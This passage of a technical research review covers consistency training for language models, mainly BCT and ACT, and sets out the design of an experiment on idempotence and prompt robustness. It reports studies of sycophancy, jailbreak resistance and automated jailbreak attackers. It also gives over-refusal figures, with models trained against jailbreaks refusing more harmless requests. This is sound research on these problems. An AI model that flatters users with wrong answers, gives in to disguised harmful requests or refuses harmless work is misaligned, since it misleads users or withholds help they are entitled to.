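The rule z ← 0.5z + x illustrates this. If noise raises x by 0.1, the result after one loop from zero is 0.1 too high. After many loops it is 0.2 too high, because the fixed point is 2x. Looping removes the influence of the starting state but doubles that of the noise. In general, if a small change in z changes F by a times as much, and a small change in x changes it by b times as much, then a change in x moves the fixed point by b/(1 − a) times as much. A network could learn an F with b close to zero for typos, but its robustness would then come from what it learned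 about spelling, not from the fact that it settles.

Huginn would be suitable for testing whether extra loops repair typos, because it works with different numbers of loops. If they do, its accuracy on misspelt questions should keep rising after its accuracy on the clean versions levels off.

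## Training a model to behave the same across versions of a prompt

Training for prompt invariance gives the model two versions of a prompt that should get the same answer, such as a misspelt question and a clean one, and uses a loss to penalise differences in its behaviour. An idempotence constraint never makes this comparison. Researchers have tested prompt-invariance training on ordinary language models, sometimes on tasks and prompt formats absent from the training data, so it is a baseline that an idempotence constraint should have to beat.

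### Learning from the clean prompt

Training starts from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain request, such as a multiple-choice question. The wrapped prompt adds text to that request that shouldn't change the answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Models often go along with a user's wrong suggestion, which is called sycophancy.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from Chua and colleagues, uses the model's own behaviour as the target. The model answers the clean prompt, and the trainer then fine-tunes it to give the same response, y, to the wrapped prompt. The loss is

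L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which falls as each token of y becomes more probable after the wrapped prompt.

BCT doesn't require anyone to write correct answers, but it also trains the model to repeat any mistakes in y. If the model says that 2 + 2 is 5 without the hint, BCT trains it to give the same answer with the hint.

The target y comes from an easier version of the input, so it can contain information that the model's response to the wrapped prompt lacks. Under an idempotence constraint, the second output depends only on the first output and possibly the same difficult input. However, BCT needs the clean version of the prompt. A trainer who adds the wrapper always has it, but no clean version is available for a message that a user has just typed.

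### Matching the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a new method, activation consistency training (ACT), which compares hidden states instead of responses. If h(p) is the hidden state for prompt p at a given layer and token position, the loss is the average over layers and positions of

‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖².

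Here h₀ comes from the model's initial weights and stays fixed, like the frozen copy in an idempotent generative network. If both sides of the comparison could change during training, the model could lower the loss by making all its hidden states alike. The loss covers only the tokens shared by the ends of both prompts, because training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge.

An experiment without any training suggested that this could work. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a wrapped prompt and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

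BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the responses to the two prompts more alike while the activations for those prompts moved further apart, so similar behaviour doesn't require similar activations.

### What happened to Gemini 2.5 Flash

The largest model in the study was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (the May 2025 version, with extended reasoning turned off). Irpan and colleagues trained separate copies to resist sycophancy and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get the model to answer it. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is the undisguised request and the target is the model's refusal.

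They also tried fine-tuning on responses from older models and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the clean-prompt response relative to the wrapped-prompt response.

| Measure (%) | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| MMLU accuracy after sycophancy training | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 66.4 |
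| Answers harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| Answers harmful requests (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 87.5 |

The sycophancy gains on this model are small. BCT improved resistance by 3 points and lowered the MMLU score by about 1 point. ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, but its MMLU loss of 2.5 points is larger than the margin, so ACT did this model more harm than good. Smaller models had more room to improve. Gemma 3 4B's resistance rose from 62% to 74% with BCT and to 73% with ACT, with no loss on MMLU.

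BCT almost eliminated successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked suspicious. The refusal rates on these harmless requests are imprecise because they come from only 86 XSTest prompts and 105 WildJailbreak prompts. They also overstate the effect on ordinary users, whose requests rarely resemble attacks.

The jailbreak training may also have made the model worse at other tasks. The BCT copy scored 85.4% on MMLU afterwards. The paper doesn't give a score from before the training alongside that figure, but if the test was the same as in the sycophancy experiment, the score fell by about 5 points.

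### Consistency in other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two losses that compare the prompts at other points in the model. One compares attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The other compares activations in the MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

Averaged over five models, attention consistency and MLP consistency both beat BCT on sycophancy with unseen kinds of biased prompt. Their biased reasoning ratios, where lower is better, were 0.019 and 0.19 respectively. ACT was best on a second sycophancy test, with 0.03.

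The ranking reversed on other problems. BCT completely removed the effect of attacks that insert the opening words of the model's reply, while the three internal methods had almost no loss to train on. This is probably because the inserted words come after everything the two prompts share. In these models a later token can't affect the hidden state of an earlier one, so the shared positions already match.

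In another test, a user rejects Gemma 3 27B's answers up to 20 times in a row, and the model often writes replies that resemble distress. BCT reduced such replies to nearly zero, but all three internal methods made them more frequent than in the untrained model. Someone who compares idempotence with only one form of invariance training could therefore choose a weak baseline by accident. BCT, the simplest of the four methods, is the safest choice because it worked to some degree on every problem.

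Some of the training carried over to unfamiliar inputs. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to keep its own identity when a prompt listed facts about one historical figure, then tested it with 44 figures, 43 of them new. BCT and MLP consistency both stopped the model from adopting any of the identities. Training Gemma 3 27B on jailbreaks with BCT also reduced sycophancy.

### Correcting the model's own attempts

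In BCT, the model imitates responses that it wrote before training began. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead have the model answer the wrapped prompt afresh at each step. A frozen copy reads the clean prompt and scores every token of that answer by

log p(token | wrapped prompt, model) − log p(token | clean prompt, frozen copy).

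If the model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the score is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the token less probable. The average of this score over the model's own answers is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The method could also help enforce idempotence because, unlike IT³, it scores sampled tokens and doesn't need to pass a gradient through the first answer. A trainer could give the frozen copy the model's draft instead of the clean prompt, but a copy that tends to repeat drafts would then give every answer a high score.

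Across three models, on-policy training cut the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, and BCT cut it to 11.2%. The training and test questions were different, but both covered the same 57 MMLU subjects, so this is a mild shift at most. In a test on safety facts, which used separate subject areas for training and testing, on-policy training beat ordinary fine-tuning on two models and matched it on the third.

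To test defenses against jailbreaks, the researchers trained a second model to attack each defended model. On-policy training blocked about 99% of these attacks. The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT. It blocked 87% of attacks according to the abstract, but 87% of attacks succeeded according to the introduction, and about 5% succeeded according to the results section. Only the 5% figure fits the results for individual models, which include attack success rates of about 12% and 4% for the two Qwen models. By that figure, on-policy training's advantage over BCT is around 5 percentage points.

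The methods differ more clearly in how much they reduce general capability. After BCT on jailbreaks, the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, fell below 10% on all three general benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics and following instructions. After training against sycophancy, its scores fell by 15 to 35 points with BCT and by at most about 7 with the on-policy method. On-policy training requires more computation because the model must write new responses throughout training.

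### Training towards the majority answer

If no version of a prompt is obviously the clean one, the model's majority answer across versions can serve as the training target. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) put each question into 4 to 15 templates and record the model's answers. If more than half agree, the model is trained to give that answer for every template. An additional loss averages the output probabilities from the templates that gave the majority answer most confidently, and moves the probabilities from the other templates towards that average. Questions without a majority answer don't contribute to training.

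They tested the method on 11 classification datasets with Qwen2.5-3B. Agreement, the chance that two templates give the same answer to a question, rose by 11.6 points on average. Accuracy, measured by F1 (a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms), rose by 8.9 points. Most of the benefit came from the majority vote, since training on that alone raised F1 by 8.4 points and agreement by 11.7. The losses use no correct answers, but the researchers used them to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

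Voting relies on the majority usually being right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model independently answers correctly with probability 0.6 under each of five templates. The majority is then right 68% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Training towards the majority increases agreement in both cases but makes the answers worse in the second.

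On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training raised Llama-3.2-3B's agreement from 59.5% to 65.1% but lowered its F1 from 35.4 to 29.8. Qwen's agreement rose by 2 points and its F1 fell by 1.5. Before training, Qwen had an agreement of 85% and an F1 of only 11, so it was already consistently wrong.

When a model makes stable errors, an idempotence constraint can reinforce them in the same way. A vote at least draws on several wordings of the prompt, some of which may avoid the error.

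### Subtracting the average effect of noise

Another approach changes the model's outputs without retraining it. If noise in a prompt lowers the score of "yes" by 2 on average, adding 2 back should undo much of the damage. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) call this average change the perturbation-induced bias. For an output M and random noise δ, it is

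E[M(x + δ) − M(x)].

Their better method fits a linear regression to pairs of clean and altered prompts to estimate a correction that varies with the input. It doesn't require the correct answers to the prompts.

The method was tested on classification tasks where the model did well with clean prompts but lost more than 1% when the prompts changed. Format changes affect separators and layout, while text changes include typos and invisible characters. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) as a percentage, averaged over tasks.

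| Model | Change | Accuracy lost (%) | Share of loss recovered (%) | Effect on clean prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Format | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Text | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

The accuracy lost on clean prompts, shown in the last column, matters as much as the accuracy recovered on altered ones. For Llama with text changes, the correction recovers about 14% of the original accuracy on altered prompts (66.4% of the 21.3% lost) but lowers it by 16% on clean ones, so it helps overall only if more than half the prompts are altered. Zhou and colleagues report a combined improvement of 16% for this case, but that figure seems to be weighted mostly toward altered prompts, of which there were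 200 for every clean one.

In a preliminary test on GSM8K, where Qwen has to write out an answer, text changes lowered its score by 34 points. Correcting an early layer recovered 63% to 69% of the drop, while correcting layer 32 made the drop considerably larger.

### Whether the gains survive a new task

Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each task. Developers rarely know in advance which tasks users will bring, so it is more useful to know whether robustness learned on one task carries over to another.

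Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared four methods on 52 tasks and eight open models, varying the capitals, spacing, separators and option labels in the prompts. They counted a method as successful on a model if it significantly reduced the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats, compared with a prompt containing two worked examples.

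Batch calibration, which subtracts a model's average preference for each answer over a batch of questions, succeeded on six of the eight models. Averaging a model's predictions over several formats succeeded on four. Fine-tuning on varied formats greatly improved accuracy but reduced the spread on only one model. Adding a consistency loss gave worse results than fine-tuning on varied formats alone.

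Seleznyov and colleagues then changed the conditions:

- When 90% of the questions in each task had the same right answer, batch calibration fell from an average rank of 2.6 to 3.2 among five methods, counting the baseline. It assumes that answers are roughly balanced.
- When the test formats combined familiar elements in new ways, fine-tuning did about as well as before. It had barely improved robustness in the first place, so there was little to lose.
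- When the fine-tuning data came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the model with two worked examples and no fine-tuning.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, examined why consistency losses don't carry over to unseen tasks. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others covering different kinds of task. One method, PPCL, penalises differences between the output probabilities for two versions of a prompt. On new examples from the training tasks, it gave both Llama models the most consistent probabilities of any method. On the unseen tasks this advantage disappeared, and for the smaller Llama model PPCL was the least consistent of the methods that trained on several templates.

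CoIN, which brings the hidden states of equivalent prompts together and pushes those of other prompts apart, had a similar problem. It separated equivalent prompts from others strongly when the researchers measured hidden states over the answer, as in training, but its advantage almost vanished when they measured at the end of the prompt, before the answer.

Simply training on many templates, with one template per batch, usually did as well or better. It raised the small Llama model's Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, from 0.210 to 0.363 on the worst template. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance. An idempotence loss could fail in the same way, falling on the training tasks but staying high elsewhere.

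Flip-Flop Consistency seems to contradict these results, but it used a different baseline. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 improved over the model before any fine-tuning for 74 of 80 dataset pairs, by 7.6 points on average. Some of this gain may come from learning to answer classification questions in the required form, which ordinary fine-tuning also teaches. Sadrieh and Štefánik avoided this problem by comparing only methods that included fine-tuning.

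### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also become too invariant. The jailbreak training used only prompts that Gemini should refuse, so a model that refused everything would satisfy the BCT loss almost perfectly. The extra refusals of harmless requests are a partial version of this behavior. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless requests with suitable answers to help, but they did not test this.

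The sycophancy pairs have a similar weakness because the user's suggestion is always wrong. A model could learn to avoid whichever option the user mentions, and the test wouldn't reveal it. Users also say things that should change the answer, such as "I'm allergic to penicillin". Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much and that their evaluations were not exhaustive.

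Hejabi and colleagues looked for this problem in the hidden states. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average distance between examples and the centre of their class fell from 0.022 to 0.018, while the distance between the centres of the two classes rose from 0.028 to 0.032. The model had therefore reduced the differences between wordings without merging "yes" with "no".

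A behavioural check needs pairs of prompts that look alike but have different right answers. The arithmetic problems of Barker and colleagues would work, since changing the number of friends from 48 to 30 should change the total. If a model becomes more consistent across paraphrases but starts giving the old total after such a change, the accuracy it has lost matters more than the consistency it has gained.

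### Rewriting prompts into a standard form

An idempotent rewriting step c can provide prompt invariance by putting the prompt into a standard form before the model f answers. The full system then computes f(c(x)). If two wordings x and x′ have the same standard form, then c(x) = c(x′), so f(c(x)) = f(c(x′)). Greedy decoding therefore gives the same answer to both wordings, and sampling draws from the same distribution of answers.

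A rewriting step adds robustness by mapping different wordings of a prompt to the same form. Like any normalising step, it should be idempotent, but idempotence alone gives no robustness. The identity map is idempotent, yet it leaves every wording unchanged, so the model can still answer each one differently.

Idempotence isn't necessary for two wordings to get the same answer, either. Suppose c turns both "wat is 7 x 8" and "What's 7 times 8?" into "Compute 7 × 8", but turns "Compute 7 × 8" into "Calculate 7 × 8". Applying c twice gives a different result from applying it once, but both wordings get the same answer.

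If c sends every wording of a question to one form s, and s is itself a wording of that question, then c(s) = s. So c(c(x)) = c(s) = s = c(x), which means c is idempotent on that question. But a loss that compares c(c(x)) with c(x) can also reach zero when c doesn't merge any wordings. To encourage merging, the trainer has to compare c(x) with c(x′), which requires pairs of prompts, as in BCT.

BCT can be seen as building the rewriting step into the model. If c removes the wrapper from a prompt, BCT trains f to respond to the wrapped prompt as it responded to the clean prompt, c(wrapped prompt), before training. The trained model needs no separate rewriting step, but its answers to the wrapped and clean prompts are no longer guaranteed to be identical.

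The same reasoning applies when an idempotence constraint acts directly on f, because a clean question and a misspelt copy can have different answers that are each stable.

c can also merge prompts that need different answers. If it turns "Which of these mushrooms is edible?" and "Which of these mushrooms is inedible?" into the same prompt, f can't answer both correctly. Even if c merges prompts perfectly, f is only as accurate on each wording as it is on the standard form.

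For format changes like those in the 52-task comparison, c could be an ordinary program that restores the usual capitals, separators and option labels. It would take little compute and could serve as a baseline for any training method. Paraphrases would probably need a language model as the rewriter. It may turn paraphrases of one prompt into slightly different standard forms, so f would still have to tolerate those differences. Hejabi and colleagues cite a 2024 method from Fu and colleagues that trains a small model to rewrite questions into wordings that suit the main model. It improved accuracy on general questions, common sense and mathematics. But a rewriter can raise accuracy just by finding better wordings, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from giving different wordings the same form.

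## Designing a test of the claim and reading its results

None of the experiments described so far trains a language model to be idempotent and then measures its accuracy on shifted questions. The design proposed here does both. It uses multiple-choice questions because a program can check the answers and the possible drafts are few enough to list.

### Building the treatment

The tester starts from an open-weight model, since the method needs access to the weights and output probabilities. Each training question appears in three forms: with the line "Draft answer: none", with the right answer as the draft, and with a wrong answer as the draft. The target is always the right answer. Durasov and colleagues trained their networks without wrong drafts, but a language model trained that way could learn to just copy the draft.

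The wrong drafts should be mistakes the model would make, because a randomly chosen option is often too easy to reject. To collect them, the tester can split the training questions in half, tune one model on each half, and keep its wrong answers to the other half. The share of correct drafts also matters, because if 95% are right, copying the draft gives the right answer 95% of the time, and training does little to teach the model anything else.

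After this first stage, the tester saves a frozen copy, F, and adds the idempotence constraint. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the model chooses option y for question x when it has no draft. Let F(a|x, y) be the probability that the frozen copy chooses option a when it receives y as a draft. The probability of ending at a after two passes is

p₁(a) = Σ p₀(y) F(a|x, y),

where the sum covers every option y. The second stage of training minimises the ordinary loss on right answers plus λD(p₀, p₁). Here λ sets the strength of the constraint, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p₀ and p₁ from their midpoint.

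p₁ is a weighted average over all the drafts, so the program never has to pick a token, and the gradient can pass through the weights p₀(y). This removes one of the two obstacles to using IT³ on text. Free-text answers have too many possible drafts to list, so the tester would have to sample some and use a method that scores sampled tokens, as on-policy consistency training does.

Suppose the frozen copy behaves like the model in the earlier yes-or-no example, which changes a correct draft to a wrong one with probability 0.05 and corrects a wrong draft with probability 0.2. If the model being trained has a 0.6 probability of answering correctly on the first pass, the probability after two passes is 0.65, and the loss pushes the first-pass probability up towards 0.8. If the two rates are swapped, the same loss pushes the first-pass probability down towards 0.2.

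The constraint therefore moves each answer towards the one the frozen copy converges to. A small pilot can show whether this is likely to help. After the first stage, the tester gives the model a few hundred labelled questions from the shifted distribution, with its own earlier answers as drafts. If the second answers are less accurate than the first, there is little point in continuing.

For a version that also adapts at test time, the tester uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small adapter, the product of two narrow matrices, to a weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an adapter of rank 8, this requires updating 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA prevented forgetting better than updating every weight did. With LoRA, the frozen copy F also needs almost no extra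 memory, because it is the same model with the adapter switched off. The tester updates the adapter for, say, three steps to reduce D(p₀, p₁) on the unlabelled question, then resets it after the model has answered.

### The comparison arms

Besides being subject to the consistency constraint, the treated model has seen drafts, taken extra training steps and used extra computation. Any of these could improve its accuracy, so each comparison arm isolates one of them.

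| Arm | What it does | What follows if it does as well as the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Uses the same questions, drafts and number of steps, with λ = 0 | The data or the drafts produced the gain |
| Majority voting | Lets the ordinary model answer many times | Extra computation is enough |
| Prompt invariance training | Compares two wordings of a question | The constraint has no advantage over another consistency loss |
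| Entropy minimisation | Updates the same adapter to make the model more confident | The test-time gain doesn't depend on idempotence |
| Sham constraint | Gives the frozen copy drafts from other questions | The stability of the model's own answer isn't what matters |

Ordinary fine-tuning should use varied prompt templates, since otherwise the treatment is compared with an unnecessarily brittle model. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that training on several templates reduced the divergence between templates roughly two- to fivefold on validation data, without adding a consistency term to the loss. Their single-template model did worse even with as many training steps as the others, so extra steps did not explain the benefit.

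The tester has to give majority voting the same amount of computation as the method being tested. In the test-time version above, a four-option question needs four passes through the frozen copy, one for each draft. Three updates take about as much computation as nine more passes, and the final answer takes one, so the ordinary model gets 14 votes. If the model answers with a single letter, sampling that letter 14 times mostly recovers its most probable answer, so the votes should come from 14 different templates or orderings of the options. If the model writes out its reasoning, the tester can sample different solutions in the usual way but has to match the number of tokens.

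The prompt invariance arm can use bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), limited to the kinds of alteration that the other arms may also see.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. On a yes-or-no question, a small update that lowers entropy can only strengthen the answer the model already favours. If the tester adapts to one question at a time, the entropy control will hardly ever change an answer, and the treatment will beat any control that does nothing useful. Both test-time arms should therefore also run on batches, where an update for one question can change the answer to another. Durasov and colleagues point out that TENT, the entropy method used on images, needs batches anyway.

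The entropy arm is easy to get wrong for longer answers. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correct gradient has two parts when a program differentiates the usual token-by-token estimate of entropy. One part makes the model more certain of each token in the answers it has sampled, and the other makes low-entropy answers more probable. Several earlier methods used only one part. Using both improved the speech recogniser Whisper across more than 20 domains, including noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents, though this doesn't establish that the method works for question answering.

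Even a correct entropy loss may be a weak control. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) notes that naive entropy minimisation can make a model overconfident or cause it to collapse. Hu and colleagues found that it could make language models worse, and instead lowered the perplexity of the question. They report gains of at least 20% on specialist subjects. Their method relies on updates that lower the question's perplexity also making the right answer more probable. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gradients for the question and the answer were compatible in 98.75% of the cases they checked. If the test has room for a sixth arm, it should be this method.

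The sham constraint keeps the loss, the frozen copy and the number of passes, but for question x it averages F(a|x, y) over draft probabilities from another question. The model still learns to resemble the frozen copy, which may itself help steady it, but it no longer learns to make its own answer stable. In a free-text version, the mismatched drafts should at least be of the right type, such as another country for a question about a country, or the frozen copy will easily detect the mismatch.

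### Choosing settings without looking at the test

If the tester chooses λ, the learning rate and when to stop training by accuracy on the final shifted questions, the treated model has in effect trained on the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) argue that a method for handling new domains is incomplete without a rule for making such choices. When they compared methods under the same conditions on seven datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as any specialised method. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

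Each arm should also get the same number of tuning attempts. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) offers a good template for this experiment because it compares text classifiers with and without a training constraint at several levels of noise. The constrained classifiers based on DistilBERT and RoBERTa were more robust to noise on film reviews. But the researchers tuned the constraint settings for each constrained model and reported the best one. If the ordinary model had fewer settings to try, that could explain some of its disadvantage.

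A test can also be unfair to the treatment if the treatment is tuned too little. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for every model and loss, but they took the settings of one consistency method from earlier work. They acknowledge that more tuning might have narrowed the differences they found.

### Choosing the shifts

The experiment needs several kinds of shift at several levels of severity, and some kinds have to stay out of all tuning.

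| Shift | Levels | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 5%, 25% and 75% of words | Training and choosing settings |
| Layout and option labels | One, two or three changes | Training and choosing settings |
| Errors from speech recognition | Low, medium and high error rates | Final test only |
| Language | Common, less common and rare in training data | Final test only |
| Subject | Near, intermediate and far from the tuning data | Final test only |
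| Events after the training cut-off, without supporting text | One level | Final test only, as a check |

The last row should show no gain, because feeding a draft back can't supply a fact the model never received. If accuracy rises there, something else is helping, such as a clue in how the tester wrote the options.

Testing at several levels of severity helps separate robustness from a general improvement. If the constraint repairs damage done by typos, the gain should be near zero on clean questions and grow with the number of typos, at least until the questions become unreadable. Durasov and colleagues ran a similar test on house price prediction, removing 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the input features. As the shift increased in their experiments, performance generally fell more slowly with their method than with the alternatives.

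Success on one kind of shift is a poor guide to success on another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often came with little or no robustness to natural variation in photographs. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one robustness benchmark could do poorly on another. Natural prompts, such as those Seegmiller and Preum grouped by user and period, would therefore be a valuable addition to the test where their answers can be checked.

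Human participants should also answer a sample of the altered questions. If they lose 8 points on the worst typos, the model can't reasonably be expected to recover all of its own loss. Taori and colleagues used natural test sets with carefully reviewed labels so that an ideal classifier would lose almost no accuracy on them.

### What to measure

The tester should first measure accuracy on familiar and shifted questions, then calculate the robustness gap from the two. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists this gap among the standard measures, along with calibration on shifted data. The tester should also record the idempotence error, measured as the total variation distance between the answer probabilities from the first and second passes. Both passes should use the final weights, since the test is meant to describe the finished model.

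The stable-error rate is the share of all questions on which the model's first answer is wrong and the model repeats that answer when given it as a draft. Dividing by all questions, rather than by errors, keeps the rate from rising just because the model makes fewer unstable errors. Suppose an ordinary model gets 30 questions in 100 wrong and repeats 18 of those answers. After training with the constraint, it gets 24 wrong and repeats the same 18. The stable-error rate is 18% both times, but the share of errors that are stable rises from 60% to 75%.

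A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the error is 20 points. An idempotence constraint could easily increase this error by raising the model's confidence in an answer that it merely repeats.

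A test of the claim needs to measure calibration on shifted data as well as familiar data. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning with uncertainty estimates, a method that adjusts confidence after training was the best calibrated on familiar data and small shifts. The paper's own method did better on three of four larger shifts, but on engineering questions its error was 20.4 points, against 12.8 for the adjustment method. Better calibration also wouldn't be unique to idempotence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained safety filters to judge paraphrases consistently and found that their calibration error fell by up to 40%, although the training didn't target calibration.

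Finally, output diversity can reveal whether a model is collapsing towards a few answers. With four options and a balanced answer key, each letter is correct for 25% of questions. If the treated model chooses A for 40% of shifted questions while the ordinary model chooses it for 27%, the constraint has probably made the treated model favour A as a stable answer. For longer answers, the tester can sample each question repeatedly and count how many different answers the model gives.

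### Effective robustness

A model can do better on shifted questions just because it has become better at the task. Effective robustness accounts for this by measuring how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on familiar data predicts. Taori and colleagues introduced it with an example of two models. One scores 80% on familiar data and 75% on shifted data, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on shifted data, but it loses 14 points to the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

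To make the prediction, the tester needs a set of ordinary models with different accuracies, which can come from tuning the same base model on 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data. Plotting their accuracies after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), often gives nearly a straight line. The prediction β for a model with familiar accuracy x satisfies

logit(β(x)) = w logit(x) + c,

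where w and c come from the fit. The effective robustness is the model's actual shifted accuracy minus β(x).

Suppose the line has w = 1 and passes through a model with 85% familiar accuracy and 70% shifted accuracy. On that line, 90% familiar accuracy corresponds to about 79% shifted accuracy, and 80% corresponds to about 62%. A model that scores 90% and 79% therefore has zero effective robustness, even though its shifted accuracy is 9 points higher than the first model's.

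Effective robustness can rise while shifted accuracy falls, so Taori and colleagues also require relative robustness, the treated model's shifted accuracy minus the untreated model's, to be positive. One of their tests scored each classifier on its worst frame from a short stretch of video. Networks trained against adversarial noise had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but those based on the ResNet-50 design had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

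The prediction depends on which familiar test set is used. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this choice can reverse the result when models have different training data. Classifiers trained on ImageNet had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on a newer version of CIFAR-10 when the study controlled only for CIFAR-10 accuracy. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy as well reduced this to 0.6 points. The arms proposed here avoid most of this problem because they share a base model and tuning data, but a comparison of different base models would not.

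The line can also bend or slope downward if models rely on a feature that goes with the right answer only in the training data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes moon-shaped relationships in such cases. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the colour of handwritten digits was such a feature, and some training labels were wrong. Among networks that had fitted the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. When training stopped earlier, the usual relationship returned. The tester should therefore plot the ordinary models before relying on a fitted line.

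For question answering, the line often fits well. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on 16 datasets and found that in many cases familiar accuracy alone determined shifted accuracy. Training methods designed to improve robustness made no significant difference, which is a reason to expect little from another such method. They also found that models answering from a prompt were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, so the two kinds need separate lines.

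### How many questions

Suppose the treated and ordinary models differ in correctness on 15% of shifted questions. Only the treated model is right on 9%, and only the ordinary model is right on 6%, so the gain is 3 points. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired answers, uses only these disagreements. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the required number of questions is

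n = (1.96 + 0.84)² q/Δ²,

where q is the share of questions on which the models differ and Δ is the gain. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as a common minimum. With q = 0.15 and Δ = 0.03, n is about 1,300.

| Aim | Models differ on | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 3-point gain | 15% | 1,300 |
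| Detect a 3-point gain | 25% | 2,200 |
| Detect a 1-point gain | 15% | 11,800 |
| Detect a 3-point change in the gap | 15% in each set | 2,600 in each set |
| Detect 3-point gains over all five controls | 15% in each comparison | 2,300 |

Estimating the gap between the familiar and shifted scores takes about twice as many questions in each set as estimating one score with the same precision, because both scores contribute noise. If the shifted questions are altered copies of the familiar ones, the tester can calculate the change question by question, and some of that noise may cancel.

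The last row is for a tester who wants the treatment to beat all five controls. With an 80% chance of detecting each difference, the chance of detecting all five would be about a third if the results were independent. Raising each chance to 96% limits the risk of missing at least one to 20%.

Small tests can reliably detect only large gains. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, a 2026 audit, gives an example in which two versions of a system differed on 35 of 200 questions. The smallest gain that such a comparison would detect 80% of the time is 8.3 percentage points.

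Power calculators can also lead to samples that are too small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results. Comparing them requires 1,028 questions. Three common tools and formulas are designed for separate samples, and a user who multiplies their output by one minus the correlation to adapt it gets 515, about half the right number.

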